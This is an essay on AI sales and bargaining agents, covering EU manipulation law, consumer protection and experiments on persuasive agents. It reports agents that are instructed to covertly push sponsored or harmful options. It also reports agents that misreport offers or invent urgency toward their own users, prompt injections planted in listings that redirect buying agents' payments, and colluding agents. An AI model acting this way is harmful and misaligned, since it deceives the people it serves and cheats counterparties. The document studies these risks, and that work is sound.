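European lawmakers had to decide how much intention to require when they banned manipulative AI. In the version adopted in 2024, Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act prohibits systems that influence people through subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative" techniques if "the objective, or the effect" is to materially distort their behaviour. The distortion must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even when people recognise a subliminal technique but can't resist its effect. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 (Radel-Cormann, *Prohibited AI practices*, 2025), and a violation can cost a company up to 35 million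 euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The words "or the effect" remove the need to prove that anyone wanted to distort behaviour, and *Recital 29* of the Act removes the need to prove that the company intended significant harm. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* read "purposefully", which seems to require intention, as covering techniques that "are designed or objectively aim to" influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy. They expressly include systems that manipulate without any human intending it, for example because training on human feedback rewarded manipulation, a description that closely fits Williams's therapy model.

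The Commission excludes manipulation that is "merely incidental", provided the company took suitable precautions where significant harm was likely. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) had proposed a similar distinction, between random behaviour and a systematic pattern that serves to cause an outcome. So the law doesn't require anyone to intend the manipulation, but it does require something close to the butterfly's kind of purpose. This is a sensible line because a regulator can compare an agent's messages across thousands of conversations more easily than it can establish what a program or its developers intended.

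The helmet agent would probably still fall outside the ban. Its remark is deceptive, and the Commission doesn't consider purpose when a technique is deceptive, but the ban also requires significant harm, and buying a helmet a day early hardly qualifies. That case would be left to consumer law. The ban applies much more clearly to a therapy agent that encourages a client's drug use, though someone would first have to find the few clients it treats that way.

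### Findings that would move each side

If models widely passed Ward's test, those who hold that only people intend would have a reason to reconsider. Such a model would drop a tactic whenever its effect was already secure, find another when the tactic stopped working, and do both in situations unlike its training. Evidence from inside the model would be stronger. If researchers found and switched off the part of a network that tracks how gullible a user seems, and the model then stopped targeting gullible users, it would be hard to maintain that the model chose its victims only in a figurative sense. Johnson could still refuse to call this intention, because she requires mental states and freedom, which no finding about behaviour could establish.

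If an agent kept writing "only two left" to people who had already paid, or stopped writing it when a tester merely reworded the product description, its behavior would look like habit rather than intention. Such results should make people who attribute intentions to today's agents less confident.

Even if intentions don't matter morally, they would matter in practice if agents that have them were harder to correct. An agent with only a bad habit should stop manipulating people once its maker removes the habit, whereas one that aims at the sale should look for another way to get it. The booking model's switch from lying to discouragement looks like the second pattern, but it happened through retraining, so it may show only that the reward was still available. A better experiment would be to block a tactic in a finished agent and see what it does next without further training. If agents that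 pass Ward's test found substitutes and the others didn't, regulators would have a reason to ask about intention even where the law doesn't require it. They would have no such reason if both kinds did the same harm and could be corrected in the same ways.

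## Sales and bargaining agents as opponents of human buyers

A human salesperson may treat a customer in ways that would be shabby between friends. She may praise a bicycle without mentioning better ones, open with a high price, keep her lowest price to herself and be charming for money. Most people accept this, and an online shop might claim the same licence for its agent. But the licence depends on assumptions about salespeople, some of which fail for software: the customer knows whose side the salesperson is on and discounts what she says, she knows little about him, and she can serve only so many people a day.

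### How software differs from a salesperson

Scale matters mainly because it lets a seller learn which sales tactics work. Suppose a new sales phrase raises the share of customers who buy from 20% to 21%. To detect the difference by ordinary statistical standards, a shop has to try the old and new phrases on about 51,000 customers in all. A salesperson who serves 40 people a day, 250 days a year, would need five years. An agent that holds a million conversations a month would need less than two days. Salespeople have always had tricks, but they have rarely known which ones worked. Scale also gives buyers one advantage, because a company can store everything its agent writes and a regulator can read it later, while showroom conversations usually go unrecorded.

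Data about each buyer can shift the gains from a sale without a single false statement. In the earlier bicycle example, with an owner's limit of 600 euros and a buyer's limit anywhere from 600 to 900, the agent's best single offer was 750. Now suppose it can work out each buyer's limit from his browsing history and charge exactly that:

| Pricing | Owner's expected gain | Buyer's expected gain | Chance of a sale |
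|---|---|---|---|
| One price of 750 | 75 | 37.50 | 50% |
| Each buyer's own limit | 150 | 0 | 100% |

The second method produces more sales and a larger total gain, which is why economists sometimes defend it, but buyers get none of that gain. No real agent knows buyers' limits exactly, but any information that narrows its estimate brings its results closer to the second row. A market trader who looks at a customer's shoes to guess what they can afford is doing the same thing, much less accurately.

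An ordinary language model may be a softer opponent than a person, even though it feels no shame. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and programs that calculate the most profitable move in the same bargaining game. The programs pressed hard and often rejected offers. People made concessions out of fairness, while the language models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers. The lack of shame becomes a problem once someone trains the model to increase revenue, because embarrassment limits what a human salesperson will do for a commission. Unlike the buyer, the agent can also keep bargaining without getting tired.

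Buyers are probably not much worse at detecting lies when they can't see the seller's face. In decades of research, people have detected lies only slightly better than chance, even face to face. They may be no better at detecting deception by software. In her master's thesis, Voo (2026) had people negotiate with advice from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which in one condition secretly worked against them. Participants in that condition did worse and consistently failed to notice the deception.

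People's trust in a machine depends on what they take it to be. In Ishowo-Oloko's prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated less with a partner they believed was a bot, but that bot was a rival player. Shoppers usually meet software that offers to help them, and the experiments below suggest that they trust it a great deal. This trust is the most important difference from dealing with a salesperson, because a customer who doesn't realise that the software represents the seller has no reason to be sceptical of what it tells him.

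### Early sales agents and negotiators

Researchers studied software that adapts its sales pitch to the customer well before language models existed. Huang, Lin and Yuan (2006), in *Understanding Agent-Based On-Line Persuasion and Bargaining Strategies*, ran two experiments with a virtual used-car seller. Its sales pitch was either relevant or irrelevant to the car's features, and its bargaining was either tough or moderate. They based the design on the elaboration likelihood model, a psychological theory that people who think carefully about a message respond to its arguments, while people who don't are swayed more by surface cues. When the agent's strategies suited the customer, they could change the customer's attitude to buying and raise the seller's profit.

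Huang and colleagues offered this as a guideline for designing sales agents, but an ethicist could read it as a warning, because the theory recommends showing a customer who isn't thinking carefully material that has little to do with the car. A human salesperson adapts in the same way, but a customer can at least suspect her of doing so.

In 2006 the designers chose the strategies, but a decade later an agent learned one through practice. For *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 dialogues in which two people divided a few objects, such as books, hats and balls. Each player saw only their own values for the objects. The researchers trained a program to imitate these dialogues, then had it practise negotiating for points, with more imitation mixed in so that it kept writing like a person. It also learned to simulate the rest of a conversation before choosing what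 to write. The version that practised for points did better against people than the version that only imitated them.

Some of the program's success came from feigning interest in items that had no value to it. In an invented example, the program and a human are dividing two balls and a hat. Each ball is worth 5 points to the program and 3 to the human, while the hat is worth nothing to the program and 4 to the human. If the program reveals that the hat is worth nothing to it, the human may propose taking the hat and one ball, which gives the program 5 points and the human 7. If the program first demands the hat and then concedes it in exchange for both balls, it gets 10 points and the human gets 4.

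People do this too, and the program had learned English from people who were haggling. Misstating one's own preferences is also one of the milder lies in bargaining, closer to shading a price limit than to inventing a rival bidder. But nobody had told the program to do it, and a rule against false statements about the goods would not prevent it.

### Shopping assistants that serve the seller

The largest recent experiment concerns an agent that looks like a shopper's helper. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 frequent readers of e-books choose one from a real catalogue, to receive afterwards. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five leading language models. The researchers marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, at random, so an agent that pushed those books was giving no information about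 which book was better. They then varied how the system promoted them:

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
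| Chat, told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of books a participant identified as promoted that were actually sponsored, and participants who noticed no bias scored zero. Moving from a search page to a chat made no reliable difference by itself, but instructing the models to persuade did. The five models did not differ significantly in how well they carried out that instruction. The warning and labels together lowered the share by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

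Only 22.3% of buyers who faced the openly persuasive agent reported any bias, but those who did usually identified the right books. Buyers therefore missed the bias mostly because it didn't occur to them to look for it. When the seller's agent hid its persuasion, its effect above the 20% expected by chance fell by about half. The strongest influence in the experiment was not well hidden, yet few buyers noticed it, which is a problem for definitions that make secrecy essential to manipulation.

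The stakes were low, however. After choosing, participants could keep the book or take one dollar instead, and between 30% and 39% kept it, with no reliable differences between conditions. Salvi and colleagues see this as evidence of conviction, because people kept books the agent had pushed as often as books they had found on their own. But more than six in ten preferred the dollar. People who care that little about which book they get are easy to steer and lose little by it. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in each persuasion condition and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points on the search page. Some people evidently minded having been steered, but most of those who had kept their book still wanted it.

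Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, studied choices that included deliberately harmful options. Their 233 participants rated four options in imaginary situations, talked to an agent, and rated them again. One option was best. In the financial scenarios, the other three were a product that didn't exist, one that was more than the person needed, and one designed to make them dependent. In the emotional scenarios, they were poor ways of coping, such as self-blame. One agent only tried to help, another had a hidden aim, and a third had a hidden aim and a list of psychological tactics.

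In a study by Sabour and colleagues, people who talked to an agent with a hidden aim switched to a harmful financial option about 60% of the time. With the helpful agent, the rate was 28.3% according to the paper's results section and 35.8% according to its abstract, a large gap either way. In the emotional scenarios, about 42% switched to a harmful option with the agents that had hidden aims, compared with 12.8% with the helpful one. Participants risked no money, so the percentages may not carry over to real purchases. But the study also screened out people whose health might make them vulnerable, which shops don't do.

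The list of tactics made no significant difference to how often people switched. A hidden aim was enough to make them switch, as it had been in Akbulut's policy conversations. In the financial scenarios, the third agent fabricated information in 3.9% of its replies and created urgency in 3.0%. It relied much more on inducing pleasure (29.8%) and changing the subject (23.1%). More than three quarters of participants found the manipulative agents helpful. Without being asked about ulterior motives, 13.2% of those who met the second agent in the financial scenarios mentioned signs of one, as did 28.9% of those who met the third, so the tactics made the agent's ulterior motive easier to notice.

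An assistant can steer people by choosing what to ask them. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested this with 40 simulated shopping cases. A sponsored product was the best choice in 16 of them, or 40%. When the assistant asked the simulated shopper a neutral question, a language model then picked the sponsored product in 40% of cases. When the assistant asked a question designed to favour the sponsor, covering only needs the sponsor could meet, the figure was 70%. Compared with the neutral question, the biased one led to a worse choice in 12 cases and a better choice in none. No people took part, so the experiment shows that the technique is possible but doesn't measure how well it works on human shoppers.

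### What is in use, and what Anthropic's agents may say

Agents that advise shoppers are far more common than agents that haggle with them. Salvi and colleagues cite estimates that 30% to 45% of American consumers use generative AI to research and compare products, and that about 23% made a purchase with its help in December 2025. Large companies have begun to put sponsored content into shoppers' conversations with AI. Haggling by software is more established between businesses. Walmart, for example, has used a chatbot to negotiate terms with suppliers for some years.

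Some software now haggles for buyers. Kern (2026) interviewed Zach Shefska for *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*. Shefska's company, CarEdge, offers car buyers an agent that compares dealers' quotes and negotiates. He argues that a dealer who would give a person a written price needs a compelling reason to refuse it to that person's authorised agent. Shefska has an obvious interest in this argument, but it bears on the salesperson's licence to bargain hard. Hard bargaining is easier to defend when the other side may bargain equally hard, and a shop that sells through an agent but turns away buyers' agents denies its customers a means of bargaining that it uses itself.

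The debate that Kern refers to began in October 2026. According to Colliander's *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026), the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how its agents should negotiate for people. The company wanted to understand how lawyers press a client's case while still respecting the need for a reasonable outcome. It was considering a signed document, similar to a power of attorney, that would set out the agent's task and rules. It was also considering how often an agent should check back with its principal. Anthropic declined to comment.

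Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to be "honest and considerate toward the other party in a negotiation" without representing that party's interests. A Claude agent selling a bicycle for its owner therefore couldn't misstate the lowest price the owner would accept. Lawyers are a poor guide here, because the model conduct rules for American lawyers tolerate such misstatements. The constitution deliberately sets standards of honesty well above those in many accounts of human ethics, so Claude doesn't have all the latitude that human negotiators ordinarily have.

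"Considerate" is much vaguer than "honest". It presumably rules out bullying, but it is unclear whether it rules out charging a buyer the most he is willing to pay, or letting a tired buyer talk himself into a bad deal. A seller may lose little by being considerate. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees sent Claude agents to trade books with one another. Colliander reports that agents with ruthless instructions did better than more considerate ones by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both sides were agents, though, and a human buyer may be easier to pressure.

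### Where a truthful agent escapes consumer law

Consumer law applies to a business's selling whatever tool it uses, including an AI agent. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, but this is roughly true only of agents that buy for consumers.

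The European Union's main rules are in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. It prohibits misleading practices, including false statements and true ones presented in a way likely to deceive the average consumer and change his decision. The remark about eleven visitors would count as misleading if a shop's agent used it to suggest a rival bidder. The directive also prohibits aggressive practices, meaning harassment, coercion or "undue influence" that significantly impairs freedom of choice. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to pressure the consumer. Regulators can consider a sales pitch's timing and persistence, and whether the seller knowingly exploited a serious misfortune.

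In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a Hungarian cable company that had told a customer the wrong end date for his billing period. The court held that a single unintended error affecting one person could be a misleading practice. A shop therefore can't excuse a false claim by pointing out that its software agent made it up.

A blacklist adds practices that are always unfair, and some of its entries show that lawmakers had human sellers in mind. For example, a trader may not tell a consumer that the trader's job or livelihood depends on the sale, even if it does. An agent has no job to lose, but it can make a customer feel guilty in other ways that the list doesn't mention.

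The tactics discussed so far would probably fare as follows when a business uses them in the EU:

| Tactic | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Inventing a rival bidder | Prohibited as misleading |
| Pushing sponsored products without saying so | Prohibited as hidden advertising |
| Pushing sponsored products with a clear label | Allowed |
| Asking only questions that favour the sponsor | No clear rule, if the sponsorship is disclosed |
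| Charging each buyer his own limit | Allowed, if the seller discloses that an automated system personalised the price |
| Calling a high price "fair" | Usually treated as opinion |
| Flattery and good cheer | Allowed, unless they amount to pressure |

The last two are common. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), language models bargained with each other over a bag of rice, and a seller that would have accepted $1.29 offered it at $1.95, about 51% above its minimum, as a "fair price". A court would have trouble calling that phrase false. The tactics Sabour's agent used most were also pleasant.

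The clearest gap in the law concerns labelled agents. The law treats people who have been warned and shown labels as able to protect themselves. Salvi's participants received a warning before they started and saw a label beside every promoted book, which is more than most shops provide. Even so, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, so most either failed to protect themselves or didn't care to.

Tailoring creates another gap in consumer protection. The legal test is how a practice affects the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Groups that are foreseeably vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity get extra protection, but an agent can target a healthy, usually alert adult outside those groups on an evening when he is too tired to argue. In 2024 the Court of Justice made the standard somewhat more realistic by accepting that cognitive biases can impair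 even an average consumer's decisions. A regulator would still have to show that the agent exploited such a bias.

Buyers in the EU can return most goods bought online within 14 days without giving a reason. This right is a better remedy for pressure than any label, because buyers can reconsider after the conversation ends. It helps less if the buyer remains persuaded or never learns that another product would have suited him better. It also covers only purchases from businesses. If the bicycle's owner is a private person, neither this right nor the directive applies to her, though a company that runs the selling agent for her may have duties of its own.

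The European Commission concluded in 2024 that existing rules leave gaps online, and it has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act on manipulative interface design, addictive features and personalisation that exploits people's weaknesses. The Commission's work programme scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The Act cannot bind sellers until Parliament and the member states agree on a text. The AI Act's ban on manipulation does little to help with everyday purchases because it requires significant harm.

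In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice, whether or not the seller intended it. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. In principle, a truthful agent could still be used unfairly. Small losses can add up to a substantial injury if enough people suffer them, and an agent with a million customers could easily take 20 dollars too much from each. It is harder to show that buyers couldn't reasonably have avoided the loss, because a seller will reply that they could have closed the window. Salvi's finding that fewer than one in four people noticed any bias is a fair answer, since people can't avoid steering they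 don't notice, but it is a weak answer to a seller who has labelled everything.

### Which of the five views fits the evidence

For agents that present themselves as helpers, the evidence favours the loyalty view. In both Salvi's and Sabour's experiments, the damage came from giving the agent a goal that conflicted with the user's. Sabour's additional tactics and Salvi's label made little difference. A rule about tactics or labels would therefore leave most of the effect in place, while banning shopping assistants from working for sponsors would remove its source. The results also support holding makers responsible, because whoever wrote the instruction to persuade could roughly predict its effect.

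The view that persuasion should be open to challenge is less well supported, at least where its remedy is a label. In Salvi's experiment, disclosure roughly doubled detection but did not significantly change what people chose. A defender could fairly reply that the label gave participants no chance to question the agent about its sponsor and get a straight answer. The effect of allowing such questions should be easy to test. These experiments give little support to Castelfranchi's claim that agents must deceive. Deception may still win an agent a few extra points or euros, as it did for Lewis's negotiator, but a biased question or a cheerful recommendation can help a seller considerably without it.

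The experiments don't test whether agents should judge their own persuasive acts, because none of them compared an agent that checked its messages with one that didn't. They also provide little evidence about honest opponents, such as an agent that tells the buyer it works for the owner and then haggles over the price of a bicycle. On the loyalty view, that agent owes the buyer only honesty. None of the experiments shows that he needs more than that, though he might if the agent knows the most he is willing to pay.

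Neither Salvi nor Sabour included a human salesperson, and this is the most important gap for deciding whether agents should have a salesperson's licence. A bookseller on commission might also have persuaded 61% of customers to choose sponsored books. To find out, researchers would have to give people and agents the same goods, commission and information about each buyer, have both say that they work for the seller, and let customers spend their own money. The price paid and the number of returns would be more informative than anyone's opinion of the conversation. If the agents did no better than the people, a shop could fairly ask for its agent to have the same licence as a salesperson. If they did much better using only true statements, honesty would no longer be enough to protect buyers, and lawmakers would have to decide how much a seller may know about the person it is bargaining with.

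## Agents that persuade other agents

If the bicycle buyer uses his own agent, the seller's agent can invent a rival bidder without any human reading the claim. It is not obvious that misleading a program wrongs anyone.

### Who loses when a program is misled

When one agent deceives another, the deceived program is the party least likely to be harmed. A bargaining agent that is falsely told there is another bidder is no worse off itself, unless programs have interests of their own, which is disputed.

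When someone lies to a software agent, the person it represents has the clearest complaint. If a buyer's agent believes a lie and overpays by 40 euros, the buyer loses as much as if he had believed the lie himself. Lying to someone's lawyer is a way of cheating the client, and lying to someone's agent is similar.

People who can afford only weaker agents are likely to lose more often. A trick that fails against an expensive agent may still work on a cheap one, so dishonest sellers would take the most from poorer buyers.

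Third parties can lose even when the agents are honest with each other. Suppose three buyers would pay up to 700, 760 and 800 euros for the bicycle, and the owner sets a minimum of 600. In a second-price auction, she gets 760. If the buyers' agents agree that only one of them will bid, she gets 600. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which language-model agents colluded.

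Lies between agents harm everyone who relies on what agents claim. *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence* (Sarkadi, 2024) describes a "Tragedy of the Digital Commons", in which agents exploit and pollute the information they share with people and other programs. Honest agents suffer too, just as honest used-car sellers do when buyers can't tell whom to trust.

### The case for fair play

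The opposing view is that two bargaining programs are like players in a game whose rules both know. Several objections to Carr's poker argument are weaker when no person takes part in the bargaining, because no trusting teenager can join the conversation by accident and each side has chosen to send a representative.

Some pretence also seems harmless. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded employees' belongings in an office market. One agent haggled for a bicycle while playing a down-and-out cowboy with holes in his boots, because the employee it represented had asked for an exasperated cowboy.

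Bluffing in poker is considered fair play because the rules allow it. The same argument works reasonably well for agents that misstate their price limits, if the market publishes a rule allowing this and admits only agents designed for that rule. It justifies little else, because poker players lose their own money, while an agent loses the money of someone who may never have seen the rules. The argument also doesn't cover false claims about the goods, such as that a car's brakes are new.

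Other tactics bypass bargaining. In a prompt injection attack, a seller plants text in a listing, and the buying agent mistakes the text for an instruction it must follow. This is like forging a client's instructions to his lawyer, which no bargaining custom allows.

### How sellers sway buying agents

Bansal and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built a simulated market to test such tactics. Each invented customer had requirements, such as a particular Mexican dish and outdoor seating. The customer's agent was told to meet them all at the lowest price. It searched the listings, wrote to the businesses' agents and paid for an offer. The score was the value of the order to the customer minus the price, and an order that missed any requirement had no value. A customer who valued a meal at 22 dollars and paid 11 would gain 11 if the restaurant had outdoor seating and lose 11 if it didn't.

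Some businesses then used fake credentials, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or planted instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, though the more aggressive planted instructions had some effect on Gemini. Planted instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the dishonest business. Fake credentials and reviews also misled the small models. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may resist better, but people will probably keep using cheap models for small purchases.

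Agents in the same market also had a weakness that sellers can exploit without deceiving anyone. Every model favoured the first offer it received, accepting it in 60% to 100% of cases, and most almost never chose the third. Sonnet 4.5, the model that best resisted manipulation, took the first offer every time in some conditions. This does no harm when the offers are equally good, but a market full of such agents would reward restaurants more for replying quickly than for serving good food.

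Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, studied more ordinary influences. They showed three models a mock shop with eight products at a time and randomly varied each product's position, price, rating and labels. For a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time, they estimated these effects:

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
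|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

A label claiming that few items remained had no clear effect on two of the models and put Gemini off, so the helmet agent's "only two left" would have been wasted on them. Ratings mattered far more. In Allouah's statistical model, a product's appeal to GPT-4.1 rises by 8.300 for each extra star and falls by 1.612 times the logarithm of its price. A seller whose rating goes up by a tenth of a star can therefore raise the price from *p* to *p′* without losing sales, where

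$$1.612\,\ln\frac{p'}{p} = 8.300 \times 0.1, \qquad \frac{p'}{p} \approx 1.67$$

That is a price rise of 67%, if the estimates hold for a change that large. With the other two models, the same tenth of a star is worth a price rise of about a third for one and a quarter for the other. Sellers therefore have a strong motive to forge ratings.

Allouah and colleagues also had another model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agents, without inventing features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying model. Three quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but two of them raised the share by more than 20 points. Some of the gains may have come from clearer information, which is unobjectionable. But consumer law usually considers how a description affects an average human reader, so it is unclear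 how the law would treat a description that misleads only software.

### When one side has the better agent

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a weak agent costs the person it represents. Nine models bargained over real electronic devices, vehicles and homes. The seller's agent knew an estimated wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget. Zhu and colleagues compared prices on 39 deals that every pairing had completed, using DeepSeek-R1 bargaining against itself as the baseline. Weaker models paid 1% to 2% more than the baseline when buying from DeepSeek-R1 and received 7% to 14% less when selling to it.

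The average price was about 1.4 million dollars, so homes dominate these percentages, and even 2% of that price is about 28,000 dollars. If the wholesale cost stays the same, a 14% lower price also cuts the seller's profit by more than 14%.

Some buyers' agents harmed the buyers they represented through their own mistakes. The smallest of the nine models exceeded its budget in about 12% of cases. Many agents revealed their budget when the seller's agent simply asked, despite instructions to avoid this, and some then accepted a price above the ordinary retail price. A human negotiator who learned a careless opponent's budget this way would probably feel lucky rather than guilty, but a company that designs its agent to look for careless opponents has less of an excuse.

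In Project Deal, AI agents traded real goods for 69 Anthropic employees in four parallel markets. In two of the markets, Anthropic randomly gave each employee either Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus sold for $2.68 more and bought for $2.45 less than Haiku did. The median price was $12. One broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people represented by each model in turn, 11 preferred the results they got from Haiku.

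Neither study traced these losses to lies, so a ban on deception would leave much of the inequality in place. People are also unlikely to complain about a disadvantage they don't notice. A marketplace could reduce the gap by offering both sides equally capable agents.

### When the user is present

Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared agents' negotiations with and without an active user in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, which covered 11,200 runs across seven games and eight models. Agents without a user worked from written instructions. Agents with a user could consult the user privately and needed the user's consent to close a deal. A language model played the user, and another judged the transcripts for misconduct, such as misreporting an offer or inventing a deadline.

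| User's role | Change in payout | Runs with misconduct towards the counterparty | Runs with misconduct towards the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | | 2.6% | Not possible |
| Present, but gives only neutral replies | −0.3% | 3.7% | 8.6% |
| Active at the start only | +7.0% | 4.1% | 8.8% |
| Active throughout | +13.7% | 5.5% | 14.3% |

Users' advice raised payouts, but their presence alone produced much of the misconduct. Longer negotiations explained only about a third of the increase in misconduct towards counterparties.

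The most common misconduct towards counterparties was getting the state of the negotiation wrong. That may have been an honest mistake, so "misconduct" is a strong word for some of this. But invented urgency, including threats to turn to nonexistent buyers, rose from 0.2% to 0.9% of runs. Agents also presented a user's flexible preference as a fixed limit in 17.4% of runs, up from 2.9%.

Misconduct had almost no correlation with payouts, and the false limits were only weakly correlated with them. A lie may still have worked in a particular game, but the result is evidence against the idea that agents must deceive to bargain well.

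An agent with an active user was more likely to mislead or pressure that user than to do so to the other side. Rates ranged from 1.6% of runs with GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% with Claude Haiku 4.5. In one run, an agent urged its user to accept a deal, saying the seller would not lower the price, though the seller had never said this. Bansal and colleagues suggest keeping humans involved in important transactions. This safeguard is weaker if the human learns about the negotiation only from the agent.

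### When deceivers spread

Simulated societies show how deception might fare over many encounters. Song, Sarkadi and Han (2026), in *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception*, gave 900 simple agents a choice of three strategies. Deceivers mislead others, truth-tellers are honest and check nothing, and investigators are honest but pay to check what they hear. Agents tend to copy others who are doing better. If a successful deception brings in 0.5 and costs 0.4, and checking costs 0.25, each strategy's payoff is:

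| Strategy | Against a deceiver | Against a truth-teller | Against an investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiver | 0 | 0.10 | −0.15 |
| Truth-teller | −0.10 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Investigator | 0.15 | −0.25 | 0 |

The three strategies cycle as in rock, paper, scissors. Deceivers exploit truth-tellers until investigators drive the deceivers out. Truth-tellers then do better than investigators, because checking lowers the investigators' payoffs, and as truth-tellers spread, the deceivers return. The cycle would end if deceiving lowered an agent's payoff by less than 0.25, because deceivers would then beat both other strategies and spread, or by more than 0.5, because they would lose to both and die out.

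Adding honest agents can increase deception among the others. When Song and colleagues arranged agents on a grid and made 13% of them permanent truth-tellers, about 85% of the others were deceivers, because they always had someone to exploit. When 29% were permanent investigators instead, 66% of the others were truth-tellers. A company that releases agents that are honest but believe everything may therefore be giving dishonest agents more targets.

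Song and colleagues also found that penalties for exposed deceivers didn't end the cycles. This is weak evidence against penalties, because under their formula, at the costs above, a penalty setting of 0.4 reduces an exposed deceiver's loss from 0.15 to 0.09.

In *The evolution of deception*, Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues (2021) treated honest information as a public good. In their model, five agents can each contribute 1 to a pool, which is tripled and divided equally. If all contribute, each gains 2. If one only pretends to contribute, it gains 2.4 and the others gain 1.4 each, before any taxes or penalties. Punishing open free-riders doesn't stop the pretender, because it looks like a contributor. Cooperation recovered when institutions investigated and punished both open free-riding and deception, case by case and without central control.

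Song and colleagues report that Sarkadi and Lewis found deception became stable only when agents had the goal of doing better than others, not when their only goal was their own payoff. Those agents were much simpler than language models, but the finding suggests that makers should reward a bargaining agent for its principal's gain and not for beating the other side.

### Reputation, records and penalties

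Reputation systems discourage sellers from cheating because it can lose them future customers. Fasli describes how eBay's ratings helped strangers trade with little insurance, and how people abuse such systems. Sellers can arrange for friendly buyers to praise them or attack their competitors, and a trader with a bad record can register under a new name. Programs could do all of this quickly and at scale. *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity* (Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring, 2016) reports simulations in which deceptive gossip destroyed agreement about who was trustworthy, and cooperation then collapsed.

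Permanent identities make it harder to escape a bad record. Fasli discusses allowing each trader one pseudonym for life, or requiring newcomers to pay a deposit. Audit logs and digital signatures also prevent an agent's owner from denying an agreement later. Google's payment protocol for agents, for example, uses cryptographically signed "mandates". A mandate could prove that the buyer authorised his agent to spend up to 800 euros, but not that the brakes are new. The system would have to keep the spending limit from the seller.

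Protocols can let agents check some claims. If the organisation that issues a hygiene certificate signs it digitally, a buying agent can verify the certificate before relying on it. A marketplace could also hold all offers until a deadline and deliver them together, which would remove the advantage of replying first. Neither measure helps with vague claims such as "fair price". Collusion is even harder to prevent because, as Fasli notes, agents can agree to it outside the marketplace.

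Penalties on principals depend on these records. If inventing a rival bidder earns the owner 40 euros and she has a one-in-twenty chance of being caught, only a fine above 800 euros makes the lie unprofitable. If good records raise the chance to one in two, a fine above 80 euros is enough. But people don't always respond to such incentives. *Punishing liars* reviews several experiments in which the possibility of punishment did not significantly reduce deception. In one of them, people became more trusting when they could punish liars, but the people they dealt with were no more truthful. A penalty can also fall on the wrong person, since an owner may not have asked for the lie, or someone may have tampered with her agent.

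### The five views with no human in the conversation

Makers remain responsible for how their agents behave, and they have less excuse for surprises because they can run two agents against each other thousands of times before release. If a seller plants text that hijacks a buying agent, the seller is at fault. The maker of the buying agent shares the blame if it released a model that it knew would obey instructions from strangers.

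An agent that judges its own messages should reject any that contain a false claim, whether the reader is a person or a program, because it often can't tell which it is dealing with and a program may repeat the claim to a person. It also needs to judge which claims to believe, since an honest agent that checks nothing is easy to deceive.

Castelfranchi's view is most persuasive when agents are persuading other agents. Two agents in a market that openly permits bluffing may misstate their limits, provided that even the cheapest agents admitted are designed to ignore such claims. They still may not invent a bidder or forge a rating.

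Discourse ethics can apply to persuasion between agents through the people behind them, even though a program can't itself accept a rule as a free and equal participant. Those people would have little reason to accept rules that let sellers plant instructions. Challenging a claim may even be easier between programs, since a buying agent can demand proof of every statement without getting embarrassed or tired.

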